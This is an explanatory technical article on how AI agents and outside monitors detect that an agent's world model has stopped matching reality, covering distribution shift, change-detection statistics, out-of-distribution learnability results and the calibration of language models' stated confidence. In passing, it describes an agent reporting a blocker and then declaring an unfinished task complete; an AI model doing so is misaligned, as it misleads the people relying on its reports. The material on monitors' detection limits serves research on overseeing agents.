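# Can AI agents reliably notice that their own world model has stopped fitting reality?

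## What it means for an agent to notice that its world model is wrong

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking an action, observing what happens, and choosing the next action based on the result. A robot arm that stacks blocks is an agent, and so is a language model that types commands into a computer terminal to repair a program. To choose well, an agent needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to anticipate what its surroundings are like and how they will respond. The model comes partly from training and partly from what the agent has seen so far in the task, and either source can lead it to expect things that do not happen. Unless the agent notices the mismatch, it may base later actions on a step that never took place, when it could have looked again, changed its plan or asked for help.

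*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents in altered terminals, includes a small example that illustrates most of the distinctions. An agent has to produce a file and plans to save it in a folder named /workspace. Its instructions don't specify that it can write there, but it assumes it can because such folders are usually writable. Someone has made this one read-only. The usual plan now fails, but the agent can still complete the task, for instance by restoring write access first.

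### Two forms of world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. This definition covers two rather different things.

One is a neural network built to predict. It takes in the history of observations and actions so far, h(t), and the action the agent is about to take, a(t), and gives a probability for each possible next observation, o(t+1):

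p( o(t+1) | h(t), a(t) )

Training adjusts the network to assign more probability to the observations that followed in a large store of recorded interactions. The observations can be camera images or text; *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to write out what a tool or a web search will return. A natural measure of mismatch is the prediction error, which is the distance between what the model predicted and what the agent then observed. Many systems predict a compressed summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself, so a low error is evidence of fit only if the summary keeps the information that matters. Zhu points out that a network which compresses everything to the same constant will predict its next summary perfectly while holding no useful information.

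A language-model agent usually has no separate predictor. Its world model consists of beliefs implicit in its weights, which are fixed after training, and in its context, the text of the task so far. Because training text often describes actions and their consequences, a model that learns to predict the next word also learns something about how environments behave. Zhu adds that this training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long sequences of steps. In the folder example, the expectation that work folders are writable comes from the weights, while a directory listing in the context might show otherwise.

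Implicit beliefs of this sort are hard to check because the agent seldom states what it expects before it acts. One remedy is to have the agent predict the outcome of an action and compare the prediction with the result, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do in *EvoBelief*. Their agent keeps beliefs about the present situation separate from beliefs about how the environment responds, and discards only the former at the end of each episode. In their chemistry example, the agent expects a compound to stay stable up to 120 °C, but heats it to 100 °C and gets decomposition products. This shows that some belief is wrong, but not which one, since the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel could each be to blame.

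### How a world model can fail to fit

The general term for a difference between the data or conditions of a system's training and those it now meets is distribution shift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the standard formal version for systems that predict an answer y from an input X. A shift has occurred between time t and time t + w if the joint probability of inputs and answers differs at the two times:

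P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y)

Sometimes a model's inputs change but their meaning doesn't, as when a weather model trained on autumn data is used in winter and receives unfamiliar readings. Khan and Sadaoui call this virtual drift. They use real drift for a change in the relation between input and answer, as when a new strain of illness alters what a set of symptoms indicates. An agent faces virtual drift when it meets a folder name it has never seen, and real drift when a familiar name no longer implies permission to write. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses related terms: covariate shift for changes of form, such as weather, lighting or a different sensor, and semantic shift for changes of content.

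How a mismatch develops matters at least as much for noticing it as what type of mismatch it is. If an administrator locks the folder halfway through the task, the change is sudden, and the agent's own record includes both the writes that worked a minute ago and the ones that now fail. If the disk behind the folder is wearing out instead, one write in a hundred might fail this month and one in ten the next. During such a slow drift, no single observation is very surprising, and the old state may not have a clear end.

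A fact the agent has stored can also go out of date without the agent seeing the change. For example, it may have noted last week that a folder was writable, and someone has since changed the permissions. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cases where a later observation invalidates a stored memory without explicitly contradicting it. A message that the project has moved to a new server doesn't mention the old folder, so the agent has to infer that its note may no longer hold. Knowledge in a model's weights goes out of date in the same way. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests agents by asking for recommendations where one candidate was the obvious answer until an event after the models' training data ended ruled it out.

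Finally, the premise may have been false from the start, as when the folder was never writable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that assumed every table had a column called "created_at" and kept inventing similar column names in its queries. A detector that compares earlier observations with later ones misses this kind of error, because nothing has changed. The error can be detected only when an observation conflicts with what the agent expected. Many experiments with a planted change, which experimenters make to the environment without telling the agent, are of this kind from the agent's point of view. In the folder example, the permissions differ from those in the original version of the task, but they are already in place when the agent starts.

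Some errors in a world model don't affect how well an agent does its task, so they don't need an alarm. For example, an agent that wrongly believes /workspace is writable loses nothing if it only reads from the folder or saves its work elsewhere. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) showed this in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* using CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took agents that chose well under one set of physical constants and ran them under another. When an agent had the wrong value for the strength of its own push, its predictions of the next state got worse the further off the value was. Over a wide range of wrong values, though, it balanced the pole as well as before, because the best choice between left and right had not changed. A constant sideways force on the cart also made the predictions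 worse, but it reduced performance too, because it changed which push was right. An alarm based only on prediction error would have gone off in both cases.

An agent should therefore be sensitive to the changes that affect its task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) makes this a design goal, so that a robot's detector ignores changes in lighting or colour but responds when obstacles become denser. Which changes matter also depends on the agent. Zhu observes that model errors in the regions an agent visits can matter more than larger errors elsewhere. Some changes leave no trace in the agent's observations, such as a second, unseen cart that never touches the first, and no detector that works from those observations can flag them. Even for visible changes, there are mathematical limits on how quickly and reliably any detector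 can respond.

### From evidence to a changed plan

An agent can have evidence that its world model is wrong and still carry on as before. Singh and colleagues therefore break its response into stages, of which four matter most: encountering the evidence, recognising it, diagnosing the cause and revising the strategy.

The agent encounters the evidence when its observations include something specific to the change, such as a message that the file system is read-only. This may never happen. If the agent saves its file through a script that discards error messages, and does not list the folder afterwards, it has nothing to react to. When a command finishes without an error but produces the wrong result, the agent can find the mismatch only by deliberately checking for it.

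Recognition requires the agent to treat the evidence as unexpected, or as inconsistent with its plan. Without recognition, an agent can have the error message in its context and still proceed as though the file existed. Wang, Bai and colleagues found almost exactly this in their collection of failed runs, where a command failed for lack of permission and the agent kept issuing commands that depended on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured a related gap by planting complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. On a set of terminal tasks, the agents found a solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. These figures are only indirect evidence about noticing a broken assumption, because a planted solution helps the agent rather than blocking it, and an agent might have reasons to leave a suspicious file alone.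 Still, they make it unsafe to infer that an agent took a message into account just because the message was in its context.

An agent that recognises the failure may still misread it. It may note that the write failed unexpectedly, blame a typing error or a passing fault, and try the same command again. To diagnose the failure, the agent must identify what changed well enough to guide a response, rather than restate the symptom. In this case, it must identify that the folder does not accept writes. An agent that does so may still report that the folder is read-only and then declare the unfinished task complete. Singh and colleagues count a strategy as revised only when the new method removes or gets round the obstacle and still serves the original task, so a failed fix does not count. The stages do not always come in order, since an agent can stumble on a method that works without understanding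 why the old one failed.

An agent notices a problem, in the ordinary sense, once it recognizes that something is wrong. Noticing that its own world model is wrong takes somewhat more. If an agent attributes a failed write to a temporary fault, it has noticed a problem but still believes the folder is writable, and that belief will mislead it again. Task success is a poor measure of either kind of noticing, because an agent can diagnose the problem correctly and still lack the skill to solve it.

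### Who detects the mismatch, and how to measure it

The agent itself may detect a mismatch and say that something is wrong, lower its stated confidence or change course. Or an outside monitor may detect it. This is a separate program or a second model that reads the agent's transcript, its prediction errors or the activity inside its network. A monitor that reads internal activity still counts as outside, because its success would show that the network carries information about the mismatch, but the agent might never act on that information.

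The same measures apply to both. The detection rate is the share of real mismatches that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a mismatch that it flags anyway. Imagine 1,000 runs of the folder task, with the folder read-only in 100 of them (the counts are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder read-only | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Folder writable | 90 | 810 | 900 |

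The detection rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%.

The 80% detection rate means little by itself, because a detector that sounds an alarm in every run has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. Experiments that examine only runs with a planted change cannot expose such a detector, because they contain no unchanged runs in which it could raise a false alarm. The stage labels of Singh and colleagues have this limitation. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when changes are rare. In the table, 80 of the 170 alarms are correct, but if the folder were read-only in just 10 of 1,000 runs, the same detector would produce about 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) met this problem with monitors for failed agent runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They concluded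 that, when failures are rare, such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. The Early Drift Detection Method, which Khan and Sadaoui survey, tracks the typical gap between a classifier's successive mistakes. It issues a warning when a statistic based on that gap falls below 95% of its best past value, and an alarm below 90%. The method suits gradual change but is sensitive to noise, which makes it prone to false alarms. With stricter thresholds, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

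AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Last Step Matters* (2026) uses it to compare an agent's stated confidence with the verdict of a monitor, a second model that reads the run, on a benchmark of web-browsing questions. Halfway through a run, the monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.560 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.933 against 0.806 for the monitor. An agent can fail a task for reasons other than a wrong world model, but the comparison gives a reason to ask when an agent can notice a mismatch, as well as whether it can.

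Detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm. Some delay is unavoidable, because a detector needs several observations to tell a lasting change from noise, but agent runs often end soon after something goes wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared two monitors on one collection of 771 failures. In 61% of them, the run ended within three steps of the point where things went wrong, and neither monitor detected any of these. The better monitor detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining, but those made up only 6.9% of the total.

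If an agent states how confident it is, we can also measure its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If an agent is right in 70 of 100 answers it gave with 90% confidence, and in 60 of 100 it gave with 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 10 points. Good calibration does not imply good detection. For example, if 70% of folders are writable and an agent is 70% confident that each one is, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence does not distinguish the writable folders from the others.

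## Mathematical limits on detecting a change

Suppose an agent's observations follow a probability distribution P while its world model fits, and a different distribution Q after something changes. The difference between P and Q limits how well any method can detect the change, whether that method is a statistical test, a second model reading the transcript or the agent's own judgement.

### One observation

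For a single observation, the measure that matters is the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outcomes, and for a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the individual gaps:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

A detector that works from one observation comes down to a set A of outcomes on which it sounds the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A), so by definition:

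detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

Imagine that the disk behind the agent's folder is wearing out, with these (invented) results for a single write:

| Result of a write | Healthy disk (P) | Failing disk (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 80% | 50% |
| Slow success | 19% | 40% |
| Error | 1% | 10% |

The gaps are 30, 21 and 9 points, so the distance is 0.3. A detector that allows 1% false alarms can therefore detect at most 31% of failing disks from one write. Here the best it can actually do is detect 10%, by sounding the alarm only on errors. If it also sounds the alarm on slow writes, it detects 50% with 20% false alarms, which is exactly the limit for that rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at any false-alarm rate ranks the outcomes by the ratio Q(x)/P(x) and sounds the alarm on the highest. The ratio here is 10 for an error, about 2 for a slow write and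 0.6 for a quick one.

The cap on detection rises quickly as observations accumulate. A simpler disk might return an error on 1% of writes when healthy and on 31% when failing. The distance is again 0.3, and one write gives at most 31% detection at 1% false alarms. But if writes are independent, a detector that raises an alarm when it sees two or more errors in ten writes will detect 87% of failing disks, with false alarms on 0.4% of healthy ones. The single-observation limit is serious only when the agent has to decide at once, for example before an action it cannot undo.

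### A stream of observations

An agent usually receives a stream of observations and does not know when a change begins. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this situation, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running score S:

S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + log( q(x_t) / p(x_t) ) )

Here p(x_t) and q(x_t) are the probabilities, or probability densities, of the newest observation under P and Q. The score rises when the observation is more likely under Q and falls when it is more likely under P. It never drops below zero, so a long period before the change doesn't build up a deficit that later evidence would have to offset. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold h.

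A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out the rate of exchange. If γ is the mean number of steps before a false alarm, then as γ grows no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

log γ / D(Q‖P)

D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over observations from Q, and so the average amount that one observation adds to the score after the change. The worst case covers both the time of the change and the observations before it. Averaging over those earlier observations instead gives the same limit, according to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that Page's method, CUSUM, has the smallest possible worst-case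 delay for every γ, and that h = log γ is always high enough to meet the false-alarm requirement.

Suppose an agent's prediction errors follow a normal distribution and a change shifts their mean by half a standard deviation. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2, or 0.125 here. If the agent can tolerate one false alarm per 10,000 steps, log γ is 9.21 and the delay is about 9.21 / 0.125 ≈ 74 steps. For a shift of a full standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5 and the delay is about 18 steps, so halving the size of a change quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the 74-step delay by only about 18 steps.

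Lorden's formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, CUSUM's own delays are nearer 49 and 15 steps by a finer textbook approximation, so 74 and 18 indicate the rough size of the delay but are not strict minimums. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a limit for runs of finite length, such as an agent's, with a cap on the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The delay grows with the logarithm of the run's length. For a shift of half a standard deviation in a run of 1,000 steps, with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the detection deadline, the formula gives a delay of about 46 steps.

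Whether such delays matter depends on how faint the change is and how quickly it causes a failure. A message that the file system is read-only almost never appears on a writable disk, so one such message is enough to detect the change. A slightly worn robot joint may add only a little to each prediction error, so detecting it can take many observations. Some simulated robots fall over before the detector raises an alarm.

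CUSUM also requires knowing P and Q. If the designer knows only that each lies within some range, a version built for the hardest pair in those ranges still works, and *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) bounds the factor by which its delay grows. Using the wrong distributions altogether lengthens the delay much more. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this on text from language models, where the change is the point at which a model starts to write things its source material does not support. Itkin tracked 33 signals for each token (a word or part of a word) and estimated the divergence at 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula then gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that modelled the signals as independent normal variables took about 41. Recurrent neural networks that learned the score from data took 11–13 tokens on the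 onsets they detected, but they detected only 24–30% of them. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the text, the average delay for the detectors was 56–66 tokens.

Most of that gap came from the learned score, which captured 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token. Rescaling the network's confidence could not shorten the delay, which depends on how well the score separates the two cases, not on its units. Itkin's 1.3 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula treats successive tokens as independent and they are not. Still, the detector in this case was far from Lorden's bound, and the practical obstacle was finding a signal that separates normal from abnormal text.

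### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. Even if the chance of a false alarm is only 1% at each step, the chance of at least one in 120 independent steps is 70%. A different kind of detector, the conformal test martingale, bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

It works like a gambler who bets that something has changed. For each new observation, the detector calculates what share of the observations so far were at least as strange, which gives a number p between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The detector starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a payoff that is large when p is small. One common choice is 0.5/√p. An observation stranger than 99% of its predecessors (p = 0.01) multiplies the capital by 5, while a typical one (p = 0.5) cuts it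 by 29%. The payoffs are fair, so if nothing has changed the expected capital stays at 1. Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses for this purpose, then gives:

P( capital ever reaches C ) ≤ 1/C

An alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives this example for a monitored stream. If the capital starts at 1, three observations in a row with p = 0.01 would trigger the alarm.

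The guarantee holds without knowledge of P or Q, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that without a change every ordering of the observations would be equally likely. An agent's raw observations are rarely exchangeable. For example, saving a file changes the directory listing, so an alarm may mean only that the task has progressed. Prediction errors are more likely to be exchangeable, because a good world model accounts for the effects of the agent's actions. The detector in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests whether a model's expected loss stays below a chosen level, and it has the same kind of lifetime guarantee. Such a detector does not respond to harmless changes, but it requires someone to measure the loss.

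Detection can be slow if the change comes late. For one type of conformal martingale, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the alarm arrives within a delay proportional to √(T log b), where T is the number of observations before the change and b is the alarm threshold. This limit is ten times as long for a change after 10,000 observations as for one after 100. Variants that repeatedly restart the martingale reduce this problem.

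### Detecting changes that nobody specified

An agent often has only examples of normal observations and doesn't know what Q will look like. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector of single inputs then works against every change. The proof covers detectors that compute a score from an input and apply a rule to that score. If different inputs can share a score, some Q differs from P but produces the same distribution of scores. Against that Q, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the detector does no better than guessing.

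For example, suppose an agent normally sees ten folder names equally often, and its detector scores each name by how common it is. If the agent starts seeing only one of the ten, every observation still gets the same score as before. Someone who expected this change could build a detector that sounds an alarm on that name. It would always detect the change, with false alarms on 10% of normal observations, but it would miss a change to any of the other nine names. A detector that scored several observations together would soon detect the repetition, but the theorem does not cover such detectors.

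Image models fail in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues discuss models that, after training on pictures of clothing, assign higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. They argue that errors in the trained model explain this better than any inherent limit, because digits would never appear in the clothing data, so a perfect model would give them zero probability.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether more training data helps detectors that must classify normal inputs and flag novel ones after training only on normal inputs. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and novel distributions in a given collection. The task is not learnable for the collection of all possible pairs. The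 main obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap, so the same input can be either normal or novel. The best decision then depends on how common novel inputs are, which a detector can't learn from normal inputs alone.

Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem, which applies even when the distributions never overlap. It rests on three assumptions. First, the family of classifiers has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible way). Second, for each input, some classifier in the family flags it as novel. Third, there is no limit to how many inputs the classifiers can accept as normal. For standard neural networks, the task without overlap is therefore learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but the number of possible texts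 is so large that the exception is of little practical use. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory to the measures that experimenters usually report and again found impossibility results.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then identified conditions that make detection learnable. Even when the normal and novel distributions don't overlap, the task can be unlearnable because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite set of examples. This holds even if the classifiers have unlimited capacity and the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. However, if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible normal one, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag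 all the others. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as examples accumulate. Detection can also be learnable without this gap if one of the distributions is smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have such properties.

These theorems therefore describe worst cases. They show that no detector can be guaranteed to catch every possible change, but they don't establish how often a detector will catch an ordinary one, such as a locked folder. They also mean that a detector's success on one kind of change is weak evidence that it will catch another, especially one that closely resembles normal operation.

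### Certifying that a classifier still works

A more modest aim than detecting every difference is to check whether a classifier will still be accurate in a new setting. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) formalized this in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. A learner receives training examples with their correct answers, and inputs from the new setting without answers. It either rejects the new setting or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it returns must have low error in the new setting, and the learner must accept whenever the inputs there follow the same distribution as the training inputs.

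The learner may accept a shift that doesn't hurt its accuracy, so it doesn't have to test whether two distributions are equal, which can take a number of samples exponential in the number of input dimensions. One algorithm computes the averages of products of up to k input coordinates, and rejects the new inputs if any of these averages differ noticeably from those of the training inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies new inputs by the polynomial's sign. This works for several families of rules, including halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The algorithm requires no assumption about how the new inputs are distributed.

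It does need the training inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such an assumption, the task is computationally hard even for halfspaces. It is then as hard as a stricter-looking task in which the learner rejects individual inputs instead of the whole setting. For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs during training and request their correct answers. A learner should also not reject every trivial shift. The one in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) rejects at a rate no higher than a multiple of the total variation distance between the training and new inputs.

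All this is proven for simple rules, not for language-model agents, and even there the general guarantee contains a term that the learner cannot check. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the tightest version so far:

error in the new setting ≤ λ + discrepancy between the inputs + ε

The discrepancy measures how differently the classifier behaves on the two sets of inputs, relative to other classifiers in the family. The term ε is a small margin. A learner can estimate the discrepancy without answers from the new setting. The term λ is the lowest sum of training error and new error that any single classifier in the family achieves. It becomes large when the relation between inputs and answers changes, and a learner generally cannot estimate it without answers from the new setting. The 2023 work had already shown that no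 learner can avoid an error that grows with λ.

### Changes that the observations do not reveal

The role of λ reflects a more basic problem. Suppose an agent assumes that folders tagged "archive" are read-only and all others are writable. On its old system, half of the folders were read-only, and the tag appeared on 90% of those and 30% of the writable ones. The rule was therefore right for 80% of folders, and 60% of folders had the tag. On a new system, 78% of folders have the tag.

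One explanation is that people use the tag as before but more folders are read-only, which would make the rule right for 86% of folders. Another is that people add tags more freely but a tagged folder is as likely to be read-only as before, which would make the rule right for 78%. A third is that the tag no longer has anything to do with permissions. The agent can't tell from the tags alone which explanation is correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy from new inputs alone without assumptions about the nature of the shift. If the share of tagged folders had stayed at 60%, the agent would have had no reason to suspect a change.

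For language models, the inputs may also omit whatever changed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two cases. The relevant fact may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, or it may be in the text but missing from the model's numerical representation of it. Standard corrections for distribution shift deal only with what the representation contains. Lin and colleagues can bound the resulting error in an estimate of performance, but the bound depends on how strong the missing factors are, which the available data do not determine.

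An agent has an advantage over a classifier here because it can act and observe the outcome. If it tries to write to a tagged folder and succeeds, it learns that the folder is writable, which it could not have learned from any number of tags.

However, an agent's observations depend on its actions. Suppose someone makes /workspace read-only while the agent is only reading from it. The agent's observations have the same distribution as before, so the total variation distance and the KL divergence are both zero. No detector can then have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate, and Lorden's formula gives an infinite delay. The agent can detect the change only by probing, which means taking an action whose result would differ if the folder were read-only, such as writing a small test file.

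Probing takes time and can have side effects, so an agent can't do it constantly. If only one step in ten carries information about a change, the average evidence per step falls tenfold, and the 74-step delay for detecting a shift of half a standard deviation becomes about 740 steps. This limit applies to every detector and to every change outside what the agent currently observes. Language-model agents often don't search for such changes.

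### When mismatches are rare

When mismatches are rare, most alarms are false, as in the folder example, even with a better monitor. If 1 run in 100 has a mismatch, a monitor that detects 90% of mismatches and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other runs will raise 585 alarms in 10,000 runs. Only 90 of those, or about 15%, will be true.

This arithmetic applies to every detector, and for routine monitoring it can matter more than Lorden's bound or the learnability theorems. For half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. If 1 run in 10 had a mismatch, two out of three alarms would be true even with a 5% false-alarm rate. It therefore makes sense to concentrate monitoring on runs where a mismatch is more likely, such as those on a newly changed system.

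Running a second monitor on the flagged runs also helps. If it has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 77% of the runs that both flag have a real mismatch, but the share of mismatches detected falls from 90% to 81%. Two monitors that read the same transcript will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller.

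## Stated confidence on unfamiliar questions and long tasks

If an agent's stated confidence fell whenever its world model stopped fitting reality, it could serve as an alarm without a second model or access to the agent's internals. For this to work, confidence must fall on unfamiliar inputs, and it must fall further when the world model is wrong than when the agent is unsure for any of many other reasons.

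### Classifiers on corrupted inputs

In the first large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues studied ordinary classifiers, mostly of images. They trained networks on clean pictures and tested them on pictures degraded by 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Distortion doesn't change the right label but makes it harder to find. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy, so it would stay as well calibrated as before.

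Calibration got worse as pictures became more distorted, whichever method produced the confidence. One standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data like the training data. It worked well on clean and mildly distorted pictures but much less well on badly distorted ones. In a test on online advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues imitated drift by replacing categories at random, and temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

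Ensembles did best overall. They average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though calibration still got worse under strong distortion.

Inputs that belonged to none of the known classes were a harder test. When Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then showed them a different dataset, most methods still gave confident predictions. A classifier has to divide all its probability among the classes it knows. It can indicate that an input fits none of them only by spreading the probability evenly, which ordinary training never rewards.

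### Three sources of confidence in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the average over an answer (usually the geometric mean) gives a first measure of confidence. This measure requires no further output from the model, but it reflects wording as well as content. A model that is certain a folder is locked may still split its probability between "read-only" and "not writable".

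Another option is verbalised confidence, where the model states its confidence as a number, say from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated like any other text and may or may not reflect anything inside the network.

The third source is agreement between samples. Someone puts the same question x to the model repeatedly and counts how often a new answer A′ matches the original answer a:

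agreement(x, a) = P( A′ matches a | x )

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared all three on 36 pairings of a reasoning model with a set of questions. Verbalised confidence had an average ECE of 26.8 points and an AUROC of 0.635 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Token probability was slightly better, at 19.7 points and 0.655. Agreement among 100 samples was much better on both measures, at 9.0 points and 0.836, but generating 100 answers to every question is impractical for most users.

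Zollo and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict agreement from a single answer. They drew two answers to each of 400 questions and recorded whether the two matched. One pair is too little to estimate agreement on its own question, but the share of matches among many questions with similar token probabilities estimates their average agreement. They used these shares to convert token probability into expected agreement without knowing any right answers. This conversion cut the ECE to 6.9 points. The AUROC stayed at 0.647 because the conversion changes the confidence values but hardly changes their order. A second version, which first learned a new score from the model's internal activity, had an ECE of 8.3 points and an AUROC of 0.685.

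They then applied the second version to questions unlike those used to fit it. Its ECE rose from 4.6 to 9.5 points when they moved it between two sets of maths problems, and from 11.9 to 15.7 points among three sets of factual questions. The simpler rule did worse on maths, with an ECE of 14.0 points after the move. The uncorrected token probabilities had an ECE of 10.1 points, so the correction made calibration worse on the new set, much as temperature scaling had on the advertising data.

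Agreement was also poorly calibrated on factual questions. Even with 100 samples and no shift, its ECE was 14.4 points, against 3.7 on maths. Zollo and colleagues warn that a model can be consistently wrong. An arithmetic slip will often differ between attempts, while a false belief in the weights can recur every time. For catching such false beliefs, repeated samples are a poor substitute for an ensemble, since they all come from the same network. If an agent's weights lead it to expect, wrongly, that /workspace is writable, all ten samples of its plan may save the file there, in perfect agreement.

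### Calibration training and new kinds of question

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately, and the training partly carries over to different kinds of questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems. Each model stated its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first number estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, so the researchers scored it against the share of several attempts that succeeded. The second concerns only the answer the model gave, so they scored it against whether that answer was right.

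They then tested the second number on three other sets of questions without further training. The table gives the ECE in points before and after the calibration training.

| Test questions | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 20.8 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.9 | 9.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.6 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 11.1 |
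| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 72.0 | 29.6 | 88.7 | 39.9 |

Calibration improved on every set. Matching each number to its own target also seems to have helped, since expected calibration error on the three unfamiliar sets was 3 to 23 points higher when Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets.

Calibration still fails on SimpleQA. The smaller model answered 78% of the maths problems correctly but only 5% of the SimpleQA questions. Together with the expected calibration error (ECE), these accuracies imply that its average confidence fell from roughly 78% on maths to between 25% and 35% on SimpleQA, which is still far above its accuracy there.

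The better calibration did not always improve detection. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than 30 points, but its AUROC only went from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had learned roughly how often it gets such questions right, but was no better at telling which ones. Finlay and colleagues found a more extreme case when they ran a rival method on the larger model. On maths, it reached an ECE of 2.3 points but an AUROC of 0.508, a result a model can get by stating nearly the same confidence for every question.

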